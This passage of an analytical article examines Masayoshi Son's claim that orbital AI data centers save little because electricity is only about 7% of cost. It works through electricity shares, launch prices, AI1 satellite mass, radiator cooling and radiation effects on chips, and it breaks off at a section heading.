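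The choice of chip supplier matters more to Son's argument about cost than the engineering does. Starmind would run on Nvidia chips closely related to those the company sells for data centers on the ground. Son counted chips among the 93% of costs that cheap electricity does not reduce, and Nvidia has no reason to charge less for chips that go into orbit. Terafab might eventually provide SpaceX with cheaper chips, but those would be just as useful in a data center on Earth.

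## Is electricity only about 7% of the cost?

If chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground, moving a data center to orbit can only save money on its other costs. Son counted only electricity, which he put at about 7% of the total. That is about right for a new AI data center in the United States, but too low for places with expensive power. It also leaves out other savings that orbit could offer, because a satellite would not need a building, a grid connection or a cooling plant.

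### How to calculate electricity's share

The 7% in SoftBank's transcript is a share of *zentai kosuto*, the "overall cost", which here means the total cost of ownership.

Electricity's share is a simple fraction:

share = E ÷ (E + C + M)

E is the yearly electricity bill, C is the capital cost spread over the equipment's years of use, and M is everything else the owner pays each year, such as maintenance, staff and taxes.

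C is the hardest to work out. The research organization Epoch AI multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which spreads the price over the years of use and adds the return that investors expect on their money. Its factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. Spending $100 on servers therefore adds $24 to the annual cost, while spending $100 on the building adds $13.

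### A one-gigawatt example

Epoch AI has modeled a typical American site whose computers can draw up to one gigawatt. They are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, forerunners of the Vera Rubin racks that Nvidia adapted for Starmind. On average they draw 71% of their maximum, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to that. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the site uses

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 h ≈ 7.1 billion kWh.

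At 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of industrial prices in the states where companies are building data centers, the site's electricity costs about $590 million a year. Epoch AI puts the site's total cost at $8.5 billion a year, so electricity is about 7% of the total.

The match doesn't reveal where Son got his number, and it is partly luck, because the share moves when the assumptions do:

| Change to Epoch AI's assumptions | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
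|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Power costs 6 cents per kWh | $0.43 billion | $8.3 billion | 5% |
| Power costs 15 cents per kWh | $1.06 billion | $9.0 billion | 12% |
| Computers draw full power all year | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 10% |
| Computers last three years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Computers last seven years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% |

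How long the chips stay useful affects the total cost more than the price of power does. If new chips make the old ones obsolete after three years, the owner has to recover their cost much faster, and electricity becomes an even smaller share of the total.

Power generally costs more in Japan than in the United States, so Son's 7% probably fits an American data center better than the ones SoftBank Corp. is building in Japan. At 15 cents per kWh, electricity would be 12% of the cost.

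Electricity's share of the cost also depends on how much chips cost per watt of power they use. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives costs for two generations of Nvidia hardware, including networking and storage. A server with eight H100 chips costs about $250,000, or $31,000 per chip, and a rack with 72 of the newer GB200 chips costs $3.9 million, or $54,000 per chip. The H100 uses 700 watts and the GB200 uses 1,200, so both cost about $45 per watt. Electricity's share therefore stayed about the same from one generation to the next.

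Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reported prices of $6 million to $6.5 million for a rack of the next generation, the GB300. That is about twice the price of a GB200 rack, but the GB300 rack draws only slightly more power. At that price, electricity's share of the cost would fall to about 5%.

### Higher estimates

Several other estimates are above 7%, mostly because they assume more expensive power. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Using Epoch AI's recovery factors, the $35 billion converts to an annual cost of about $6.8 billion, which makes electricity 16% of the total. Bernstein's electricity figure is based on 15 cents per kWh and full power all year. With Epoch AI's electricity bill instead,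 the share drops to 8%.

The lower, industrial price is the better guide for a large American data center, because a site that uses as much electricity as a city buys it more like a steelworks than like a shop. Wing VC quotes official average prices for June 2026 of 9.17 cents per kWh for industrial customers and 14.19 cents for commercial customers, a category that includes shops and offices.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a similar estimate from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn for Nvidia's newest racks. Foxconn also estimates that the electricity would cost about $1.3 billion a year. If the spending is split between computers and buildings as in Bernstein's estimate, electricity is about an eighth of the total.

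Morgan Stanley's model gives the highest share for electricity. Wccftech reports that it covers a 100-megawatt site, with $660 million of infrastructure spread over ten years and up to $2.27 billion of GPUs spread over four, or at most $634 million a year together. A site with GB200 racks costs $807 million a year in total, which leaves at least $172 million, or 21%, for operating costs. Morgan Stanley based the operating costs on an average of electricity prices around the world. If electricity makes up all of them, the site pays the equivalent of about 20 cents for each kWh its computers could use, more than twice the American industrial price.

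Musk heard a version of Son's argument before Son made it. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison interviewed him for Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Patel told Musk that energy was only 10–15% of a data center's total cost of ownership, and that this was presumably the part he would save by going to space.

### Where 40 to 60% comes from

Some supporters of orbital data centers use a far higher figure. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) repeats a claim from a SpaceNews article that electricity accounts for 40% to 60% of a ground data center's annual expenses. If electricity made up that share of the total cost of ownership, halving the price of power would cut the total by 20% to 30%, and Son's argument would be much weaker.

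The likely origin is a 2024 announcement by the market research firm IDC, which reported that electricity accounts for 46% of total spending at data centers that companies run for themselves and 60% at those of service providers (IDC, 2024). The numbers come from a study of what IDC calls "datacenter facilities spending", which drew on a survey of 766 operators. "Facilities" usually means the building and the equipment that powers and cools it, so the total probably leaves out the servers. Some service providers rent space to customers who bring their own servers, which may be why electricity is a larger share of service providers' spending.

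In Bernstein's estimate, servers, networking and storage make up about $20 billion of the $35 billion. With electricity at 15 cents per kWh, leaving out this equipment raises electricity's share of the site's yearly cost from 16% to 40%.

Older data centers also had cheaper servers. Suppose an ordinary server costs $5,000, draws 400 watts all year and needs another 200 watts for cooling and other overheads. With Epoch AI's electricity price and recovery factor, it costs $1,200 a year to own and about $440 a year to power. Electricity is then 27% of that total, and less once the building is included. Cheap servers can explain a share well above 7%, but the share would reach 60% only if the calculation left out the servers or power cost far more.

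IDC didn't base its cost projections on a large AI site either. Its example had one megawatt of computers running at half capacity, with overheads of 50% instead of the 14% that Epoch AI assumes.

The SpaceNews figures that Thummala and Falco quote also include a yearly electricity bill of $5 million to $10 million for "hyperscale" sites, the industry's term for the very largest. At Epoch AI's prices, that would power a site of roughly 8 to 17 megawatts. Electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $590 million a year. The price would have to be about 74 cents per kWh, nine times what Epoch AI assumes, for electricity to reach even 40% of that site's total cost.

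### What cheaper electricity could save

Halving the price of electricity would save 3.5% of the total cost using Son's figure and 7.5% using Patel's upper figure. Even at Morgan Stanley's high electricity prices, the saving would be no more than about 11%.

Data center operators could save more by paying less for chips on Earth than by eliminating their electricity bill. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for 29% of the cost of building an AI data center. Spread over the life of the chips, that is about $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt, four times Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity bill. Persuading Nvidia to give up a quarter of this profit would save a buyer about as much as free electricity. Bernstein also calculates that using racks with custom AI chips, whose makers earn lower margins, would cut the construction cost by about 19%. This would save about $1.6 billion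 a year per gigawatt, nearly three times the electricity bill.

The comparison between China and the United States points the same way. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* tested whether China's cheaper electricity could make up for America's better chips. It concluded that it could not and that the United States could build much more cost-efficient data centers, though access to a better Nvidia chip, the H200, would make China more competitive.

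Because the share is small, operators can also afford expensive power. If electricity is 7% of the total cost, doubling its price raises the total by only 7%. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power. This helps Son's case, because data centers on the ground can compete even if they run on costly electricity from generators and batteries. But a company willing to pay double for power might also pay a great deal to get it a year sooner, and Son's 7% figure does not measure the value of getting power sooner.

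### The other 93% is not all chips

Son weighed the costs of orbit against the savings on electricity alone. But part of the other 93% of the cost is for buildings and machinery that an orbital data center would not need.

Bernstein puts the cost of one GB200 rack, including its share of the site, at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. For a gigawatt, the infrastructure costs nearly $15 billion. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the whole budget, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. A satellite would carry solar panels, batteries and radiators in place of this equipment.

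Applying Epoch AI's recovery factors and electricity bill to Bernstein's prices divides every $100 of cost, excluding upkeep, into about $66 for computing hardware, $26 for physical infrastructure and $8 for electricity. On Son's reasoning, orbit saves money only if it adds less than $8 in other costs. The correct limit is closer to $34, since an orbital operator would also avoid the infrastructure costs. That limit is generous to orbit, because the operator would still need ground stations and satellite versions of some of the power equipment.

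A weaker version of Son's argument therefore holds. Cheap electricity alone can't justify putting data centers in orbit, but the total saving could exceed 7%.

Turyshev (2026) makes a fuller comparison in *Orbital Data Centers*. He assumes that infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, or $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. To compete, an orbital operator has to build and launch its satellites, connect them to the ground and run them for less than that. Bernstein's figure of about $15 billion is near the low end of the range, where an orbital operator's costs would have to be lowest.

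The operator would have less to spend on satellites and launches than the ground infrastructure costs, because a building can outlast several sets of chips. If nobody replaces the chips in orbit, the solar panels and radiators are useless once the chips are obsolete or broken, so the operator has to recover the cost of the whole satellite at the faster rate used for servers. On the figures above, infrastructure and electricity on the ground cost about $2.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Dividing that by the recovery factor of 0.24 gives a budget of about $10.5 billion for satellites and launches, or $10,500 per kilowatt, before any spending on ground stations and operations.

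## What would computing in orbit cost?

If ground infrastructure costs what Bernstein estimates, SpaceX can spend about $1.6 million on building and launching one AI1, excluding chips, before computing on the ground becomes cheaper. Launching it on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, would cost about $7 million at the list price.

Son was therefore right at 2026 prices. Whether he stays right depends mainly on the future cost of a Starship launch and of building each satellite. SpaceX promises "low-cost" computing on its Starmind page but gives neither figure there.

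### What orbit adds and what it removes

Bain & Company assumes that chips cost about the same per kilowatt in orbit as on the ground, so the difference in cost comes from everything else. An orbital operator doesn't pay for a building, a cooling plant, a grid connection or electricity, but it does pay for the launch, solar panels, batteries, radiators, a satellite body with thrusters and lasers, and ground stations to receive the results.

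Protecting chips from radiation adds to the cost. Radiation-hardened chips exist, but van Berkel rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations old. The alternative is to shield ordinary chips. Google's researchers assumed shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter, so much of the cost of shielding comes from launching it.

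The operator also has to replace the equipment sooner, because a satellite in low orbit lasts about five years, far less than a building. When a chip fails in orbit, nobody can swap it, so some of the capacity of the panels and radiators that supported it goes unused. Forethought estimates that an operator might need 38% more of this supporting hardware over five years to make up for failed chips.

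Son counted maintenance among the added costs of orbit. Musk counts it as a saving, and has written that the satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Van Berkel puts labor and maintenance at $200 million to $300 million a year for a one-gigawatt site on the ground, around 3% of Epoch AI's total. An orbital operator would avoid most of that cost, but only because repairs are impossible. Son's argument is stronger because the operator would lose the income from chips that fail.

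### What a launch costs now

Reports on Son's remarks often quote a launch cost of $2,720 per kg to low Earth orbit. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this figure from NASA and dates it to 2018, and it is now outdated and too low. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives the Falcon 9's list price as about $74 million for up to 22.8 tons, or $3,250 per kg. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google use $3,600 for the reusable version, which carries less because it has to keep some fuel to land its booster. They calculate $1,800 for the larger Falcon Heavy, which is closer to Forethought's figure of roughly $1,500.

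These are prices for customers who fill a whole rocket. SpaceX pays only its own costs when it launches its own satellites, and the highest estimate of its profit margin that Google's team found is 75%. At that margin, a Falcon 9 launch would cost SpaceX about $800 per kg. This large advantage over competitors is one reason why Musk may be able to afford computing in orbit even when launch prices are too high for a startup.

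The startups may soon find launches harder to book and more expensive. SpaceX plans to retire the Falcon 9 in 2028, and *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes booking launches after that as the hard part of Starcloud's plan. *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say* (Russell, 2026) reports that SpaceX's competitors want to change how the industry sets prices. They would prefer higher prices, and may be able to get them once the Falcon 9 is gone.

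### How heavy is AI1?

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton could mean that AI1 weighs either 1.7 or 2.1 tons. Quartz (2026) reports that the satellite's solar panels produce 150 kilowatts in total, the same as its peak computing power, so 2.1 tons is more likely. ABI Research's *SpaceX Just Solved Starmind and the Space Industry’s Biggest Bottleneck* gives an estimate of 30 to 50 satellites per Starship. If the rocket carries 100 tons, each would weigh between 2 and 3.3 tons.

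The AI1 satellite would be very light for its power, at 14 kg for each kilowatt its panels produce. SpaceX's Starlink satellites weigh about 20 kg per kilowatt. The designs are at least comparable, since AI1 would replace a Starlink satellite's big antennas with computers and larger radiators.

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds up the parts and gets much higher weights. His example satellite, which supplies its computers with one megawatt, needs 5,640 square meters of solar panel and 2,500 square meters of radiator. Together these weigh 29 kg per kilowatt. A body, shielding and communications equipment bring the total to 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. On the same basis, average computing power, AI1 weighs only 18 kg per kilowatt.

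Turyshev assumes panels that produce 100 watts per kg, but the best in the survey he cites produce 165, and radiators can weigh less than half what he assumes. With the lightest of both and no allowance for losses or aging, AI1's panels and radiators would weigh about 1.4 tons. In a 2.1-ton satellite, that leaves 0.7 tons for the computers and the body. Space Insider's figure for Nvidia's H100 servers is 16.3 kg per GPU, so 72 GPUs packaged the same way would weigh 1.2 tons. SpaceX would have to cut much of that weight, which is plausible because the rack needs no steel cabinet or fans in orbit. The examples below use 2.1 tons, but the finished satellite could easily weigh more.

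### One satellite against the ground

Son compared the added costs of orbit with the cost of the electricity it would save. Running 120 kilowatts of computers for five years takes 5.3 million kWh, which costs $0.32 million at 6 cents per kWh. Launching AI1 costs $5.8 million at the 2018 price, 18 times as much as the electricity, and $7 million at the current price. Even at $200 per kg, which many supporters of orbital data centers hope for, the launch would cost $0.43 million, still more than the electricity.

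That comparison assumes cheap power, which slightly favors data centers on the ground. At Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kWh, plus its 14% for cooling and other overheads, the electricity costs $0.5 million. Even if the satellite were free, launch prices would have to fall to between $150 and $230 per kg for the launch to cost no more than the electricity.

The fairer test also credits orbit with the building and machinery it avoids. The break-even launch price is then

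(G − S) ÷ m

where G is the value of everything avoided on the ground, S is the cost of the satellite without its chips, and m is its weight. At Bernstein's price of about $15,000 per kilowatt, ground infrastructure for 150 kilowatts costs $2.25 million. Epoch AI's recovery factor for buildings, 0.13, turns this into $293,000 a year, and electricity adds $100,000. A satellite that lasts five years needs the higher factor of 0.24, so the same $393,000 a year pays for $1.6 million of satellite and launch.

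S is the hardest to find. S&P Global reports that a communications satellite costs about $1.4 million to build and launch. This is only a rough stand-in for AI1. It includes a launch, which makes it too high, but AI1 would be almost four times as heavy as the lightest current Starlink design, which probably makes it too low. The table shows how the break-even price changes over the range that Turyshev assumes for the cost of ground infrastructure:

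| Ground infrastructure, per kilowatt | Budget for one AI1 and its launch | Break-even launch price if the satellite is free | Break-even launch price if it costs $1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1.2 million | $570 per kg | None |
| $15,000 | $1.6 million | $760 per kg | $110 per kg |
| $20,000 | $2.0 million | $950 per kg | $300 per kg |
| $40,000 | $3.7 million | $1,710 per kg | $1,060 per kg |

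Every launch price in the table is well below the $3,250 per kg that a Falcon 9 customer pays. The most likely is around $110 per kg, because Bernstein's figure comes from an itemized budget for a real type of site. If AI1 turned out heavier, at Turyshev's working figure of 40 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 4.8 tons and the launch price would have to drop to about $50 per kg. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground stations and operations would also lower the required launch price by $70 per kg.

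Break-even prices make the contest look closer to all-or-nothing than it is, because they leave out the chips. A rack like the one AI1 would carry costs about $6 million. Including it, computing on the ground costs $7.6 million for the same five years of use:

| Launch price per kg | Launch of one AI1 | Total in orbit, with chips | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,250 | $7.0 million | $14.4 million | 88% more |
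| $1,500 | $3.2 million | $10.6 million | 39% more |
| $500 | $1.1 million | $8.5 million | 11% more |
| $200 | $0.4 million | $7.8 million | 3% more |
| $60 | $0.1 million | $7.5 million | 1% less |
| $15 | $0.03 million | $7.4 million | 3% less |

At today's prices, computing in orbit costs nearly twice as much as on the ground. Below about $500 per kg, the launch price hardly matters. At $200, the extra cost is small enough that a company unable to get power on the ground might happily pay it. But even with a free launch, AI1 would save only about 3%, or 21% if the satellite were free as well. Son was therefore right that there is little to gain when most of the money goes on chips.

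### What the cost studies found

Of the academic studies, Van Berkel's is the most favorable to computing in orbit. He assumes a launch price of $200 per kg and uses Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, which means a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 10,000 tons. Launching it would cost $2 billion, which he calls modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt site on the ground. He concludes that inference in orbit looks promising, though training would cost over 100 times as much because of the slow links between satellites.

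The $2 billion figure depends heavily on both weight and launch price. At AI1's announced weight, a gigawatt comes to 14,300 tons, which would cost $46 billion to launch at the current Falcon 9 price. A larger problem is that van Berkel leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so he compares launch costs alone with the cost of an entire data center, including its chips. His ground budget is also unusually high, with $26 billion to $40 billion for power equipment, cooling, land and construction, compared with Bernstein's $15 billion. This increases the potential savings from moving to orbit.

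Turyshev's test is stricter because it puts the launch and the satellite on the same side:

(L + B) × m ≤ C

L and B are the costs of launching and building each kilogram, m is the weight per kilowatt, and C is the cost of infrastructure on the ground. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the limit for launch and satellite costs combined is $250 to $1,000 per kg. A Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. *Space AI Infrastructure* repeats the limit and puts the gap at about ten times, near the high end of that range.

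For AI1, at 18 kg per kilowatt, the limit in Turyshev's formula rises to between $560 and $2,200 per kg, so the satellite's weight explains more than half of his disagreement with SpaceX. He also finds that orbit is more attractive for computers that share a communications network's satellites and ground links. SpaceX would have part of that advantage, since Starmind would send its results through Starlink. But Starmind's customers would mostly be on Earth, and serving them is the hardest of the three cases he considers.

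Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. AI1's 88% premium at the current launch price falls inside that range. Such comparisons differ partly because some include the chips and others don't. A calculator by the space engineer Andrew McCalip gives $42.4 billion for a gigawatt in orbit, almost three times the ground cost, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. That implies a little over $14 billion on the ground, about Bernstein's figure for infrastructure alone. Adding Bernstein's $20 billion for computing hardware to both totals would reduce the ratio to about 1.8.

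Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* contains a similar confusion. It estimates that a watt of capacity, before computing hardware, costs about $75 in orbit and $17 on the ground, mostly because of the rocket. It then suggests that orbit is becoming competitive because Nvidia's next generation of data centers may cost $100 per watt, but most of that is for chips, which an orbital operator also has to buy. If $17 of the $100 is infrastructure, the chips cost $83, and the total in orbit is $158. Orbit still costs $58 more per watt, although that difference is a smaller share of the total when chips are expensive.

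### How far could launch prices fall?

All the favorable estimates depend on Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX intends to reuse completely. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most careful projection of its price, using two methods.

The first is a learning curve. They found that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram had fallen by about 20% each time the total weight it had launched doubled. They extended that trend from the Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kg and 400 tons launched. The price would reach $200 per kg after a little under ten more doublings, when the total launched reached 370,000 tons. That is about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 a year until 2035. If SpaceX launched 72% less weight, the price would be about $300 per kg.

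The trend has not held since the Falcon Heavy appeared. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. Even if all of them had been the early 260 kg model, the total mass launched would have grown to about 3,000 tons, almost three doublings, so prices should have halved. Instead, the Falcon 9's list price has risen by a fifth since 2018, somewhat less than inflation. The sharp drops in the Google team's data came when SpaceX introduced a new rocket, so Starship could well bring another, but the number of flights is a poor guide to how large that drop will be.

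SpaceX has had little competition, so its costs may have fallen much more than its prices. The second method estimates what a Starship launch would cost SpaceX, using published plans for the rocket's fourth version. Without reuse, the estimate is $460 per kg. It drops below $60 if SpaceX flies each part ten times, and below $15 with a hundred flights. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kg. These figures assume that refurbishing the rocket between flights costs about 1% of its value, as it does for the Falcon 9. If refurbishment costs 15%, the estimate for a hundred flights is still only $38 per kg.

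ABI Research estimates that a single Starship would need to complete close to 100 reuse flights before the launch cost fell under $500 per kg, the point at which it thinks launch costs start to favor orbital data centers. Google's team estimates a cost below $500 per kg even without reuse. At 100 flights, ABI's estimate is more than 30 times Google's. Starship has reached orbit only twice, so there is no flight record to show which estimate is closer.

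Google's team calculates that at $200 per kg, launching a kilowatt of solar power on a satellite like Starlink's would cost $810 per year of use. Electricity for a kilowatt of computers on the ground costs $570 to $3,000 a year, depending on the region. The team concludes that the two could be "roughly comparable", but says this is not a full economic analysis. The comparison excludes the cost of building the satellite, because the team treats infrastructure as a separate cost from power. The conclusion holds only if a satellite costs no more per year than the building it replaces. Google also has an interest in the outcome, since it owns a significant stake in SpaceX.

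### The most favorable estimates

Musk's prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI by 2028 at the latest is the boldest, and SpaceX's Starmind page has no calculation to support it. SpaceX claims there that AI1 cuts the power used for cooling by "an order of magnitude" because it has no chillers, cooling towers or fans. That may be true, but cooling and other overheads account for only about an eighth of a modern site's electricity, so eliminating nine-tenths of them would lower the total cost by less than 1%.

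SpaceX's advantages are that it launches at cost and already mass-produces satellites. If Starship reaches $60 per kg, launching AI1 would cost $0.13 million, and SpaceX could match the cost of computing on the ground by building the satellite, without chips, for $1.5 million, or about $700 per kg. If S&P Global's $1.4 million refers to satellites of 575 kg, like the lightest Starlinks, they cost $2,400 per kg, including launch. SpaceX says that AI1 is simpler than a Starlink satellite and that its new factory in Bastrop, Texas, will build thousands. Even with cheap launches, that simplicity and volume would have to reduce the price per kg by perhaps two-thirds.

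Starcloud's estimates have varied more than anyone else's. Canales contrasts the company's launch price of $30 per kg with the $500 its chief executive cited in March. Sacra's *SpaceX could capture orbital compute* also ties Starcloud's competitiveness to a price of about $500 per kg, expected around 2028 to 2029. Launching an AI1 would cost $64,000 at the lower price and $1.1 million at the higher one. At $500 per kg, such a satellite could compete with Bernstein's ground site only if it cost less than $0.6 million to build.

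Forethought is more cautious, estimating that solar power in orbit could match the cost of power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kg and would be cheaper than every current source at about $50. AI1's break-even price of $110 lies between the two. BCG, a consultancy, expects satellites to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040. Its forecast concerns uses for which orbit has some special advantage, so it does not depend on orbit being cheaper in general.

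The optimists' case also depends on the satellites lasting. Turyshev calculates that if an operator loses 10% of them a year, each unit of computing delivered over five years costs 27% more. He applies this increase to the infrastructure, but the chips are lost along with the satellite. On a $6 million rack, 27% is $1.6 million, which is as much as AI1 saves by not needing a building or paying for power.

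## Can computers in orbit be cooled, repaired and connected?

These cost comparisons assume that a rack in orbit does as much work as one on the ground. It would do less if its chips ran too hot, broke down or had to wait for data. At the meeting, Miyakawa said that getting rid of heat was very difficult, and Son mentioned maintenance and the delay that distance causes.

A satellite like AI1 could probably cope with the problems of cooling, repair and connection when it runs a trained model to answer questions, although it would have little spare cooling capacity. Training a large model across thousands of satellites is much harder because the links between them are far too slow.

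### How hot would AI1's radiators get?

A radiator in a vacuum follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the heat it emits in watts, A is the area of its emitting surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins (the Celsius temperature plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator.

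Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* puts AI1's radiators at 110 square meters. If that is the size of the panels and they emit from both faces, the emitting surface is 220 square meters. If it already counts both faces, or if only one face emits, the surface is 110 square meters. The difference matters a great deal:

| Heat to remove | Temperature with 220 m² of emitting surface | Temperature with 110 m² |
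|---|---|---|
| 120 kilowatts (average) | 48°C | 109°C |
| 150 kilowatts (peak) | 67°C | 131°C |

The larger surface is almost certainly the right interpretation. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips. Nvidia requires its chips to stay below 105°C, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. A radiator hotter than the chips would need a heat pump, but SpaceX's Starmind page describes AI1 as having no chillers.

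The radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth, which Feilden and colleagues calculated at 137 watts per square meter. At that rate, it absorbs an extra 15 kilowatts, and its temperature rises to about 58°C at average power and 75°C at peak power. The designers of the integrated panel estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chips can use coolant of up to 60°C before throttling. AI1 could then run at average power with a margin of two degrees, but could run at peak power only briefly. The two-degree margin is optimistic because it assumes that the whole radiator is as hot as the coolant.

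Even below that limit, hotter coolant slows the chips. The same designers estimate that a Rubin chip runs at 2.38 gigahertz with coolant at 45°C, which is typical on the ground, and 14% slower, at 2.05 gigahertz, with coolant at 60°C. On a $6 million rack, that slowdown wastes more than $800,000 worth of chips, about half of what AI1 saves by not needing a building or paying for power. The designers extrapolated these speeds from a single published operating point, so the loss could be smaller or larger.

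Musk has since made AI1 harder to cool. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he raised its average power to about 160 kilowatts and its peak to about 250, with batteries supplying part of the peak. SpaceX's page still listed the lower figures in August. With coolant at 60°C, shedding 160 kilowatts of heat would take about 143 square meters of radiator panel, 30% more than SpaceX has announced.

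The radiators' weight would be a bigger obstacle than their size. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* compares AI1 with the International Space Station, whose cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter. Temperature explains part of the difference, because the station's coolant is only a few degrees above freezing and a surface at 60°C emits about twice as much heat. But Forethought estimates that radiators of the station's generation shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's radiators would weigh nine tons, more than four times what the whole satellite should weigh.

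Forethought expects radiator panels of coated carbon fiber to reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 330 and 710 kg. Prototypes have shown that the material conducts heat well enough, but nobody has flown such a radiator at the size an orbital data center needs.

Musk tells critics it is "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and he points to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. That experience is relevant, but Google estimates that the solar panels on a current Starlink satellite produce about 28 kilowatts, so AI1 would have to get rid of at least four times as much heat.

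### A panel that is its own radiator

AI1's pumps have to carry heat away from one very hot place. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the startup Rendezvous Robotics, described servers in orbit as "little volcanoes" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). A team at the University of Austin, which designed the integrated panel, would spread the chips out to avoid concentrating the heat.

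Each of its panels is 1.7 meters square, about 6 millimeters thick, and supplies one kilowatt to the chips. Solar cells cover the front, and a vacuum gap behind them blocks most of their heat. The back of the panel is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box containing a little water at low pressure. Heat from the chips boils the water, the vapor spreads out and condenses on cooler parts of the back, and a wick returns the liquid to the chips, all without a pump or other moving parts. The back radiates heat at about 35°C, and the chips run at about 41°C.

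The team estimates that chips this cool would run 27% faster than chips with coolant at 60°C and use about a quarter less energy per word. But the radiator has to be as large as the solar array, with about three times the area per kilowatt of AI1's radiator. The team keeps the weight down by using the radiator to hold up the solar cells. It calculates that one Starship could carry a 150-ton satellite with about 16,000 panels and 16 megawatts of computing power, or 112 kilowatts per ton, compared with 70 for AI1.

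None of this has been built. The unrolled satellite would be about 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long, and the team regards failure to keep it flat as the most urgent structural risk. The design also depends on custom chips and very thin solar cells, and its 3 millimeters of plastic shielding may not stop enough radiation. But it shows that heat sets no fixed limit on computing in orbit, because a designer can keep the chips cooler by adding more radiator. *Space-CIM* (2026) addresses the same problem by reducing the heat that chips produce, using processors that do calculations inside their memory.

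### What radiation does to the chips

Over months and years, protons and other fast particles from space build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until the chip no longer works properly. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1, or crash the computer.

The best public evidence on how AI chips cope with radiation comes from a test by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google. They put a Trillium, one of Google's AI processors, and its host computer in a proton beam at a cyclotron in California. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a language model while the beam hit it.

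The team expects a chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum in a dawn-dusk orbit to receive about 150 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 over five years. The memory first showed faults at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried, although only one chip received that much. Gradual damage therefore looks like a small problem over a satellite's five-year life. However, the test beam contained only protons, so it did not cover the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which can do more damage with a single hit.

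Sudden errors were more common. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once per 17 rads, which would be nine times a year in orbit. For a model that answers one question a second, Google's team estimates about one error per three million answers, probably few enough for inference.

The same error rate is a much bigger problem for training. If Nvidia's GPUs are as sensitive as Google's chip, the 72 in one AI1 would make one or two silent errors a day. If 8,000 of these satellites trained one model together, there would be one every six seconds. An error in inference may spoil one answer, but in training it can spread to every copy of the model. The memory in Google's chip also had errors that it detected but could not correct, about one per 44 rads, and these stopped the test program. Across 8,000 satellites, one would occur every 16 seconds. Google's team says the effect on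 training needs more study.

Operators can reduce radiation damage with shielding or error-correcting software, as Scientific American notes. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends software that regularly checks memory and repairs flipped bits, repeats the most important calculations, and saves progress so that a crash loses only the work done since the last save. The software could take these precautions more often in the parts of an orbit where radiation is strongest.

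Some chips need more protection from radiation than others. Van Berkel reports that Starlink satellites use radiation-hardened versions of two processors. AI1 could use hardened processors to steer the satellite and control its power, and ordinary GPUs for the AI work, where a mistake would not cause the loss of the satellite.

### What happens when a part fails?

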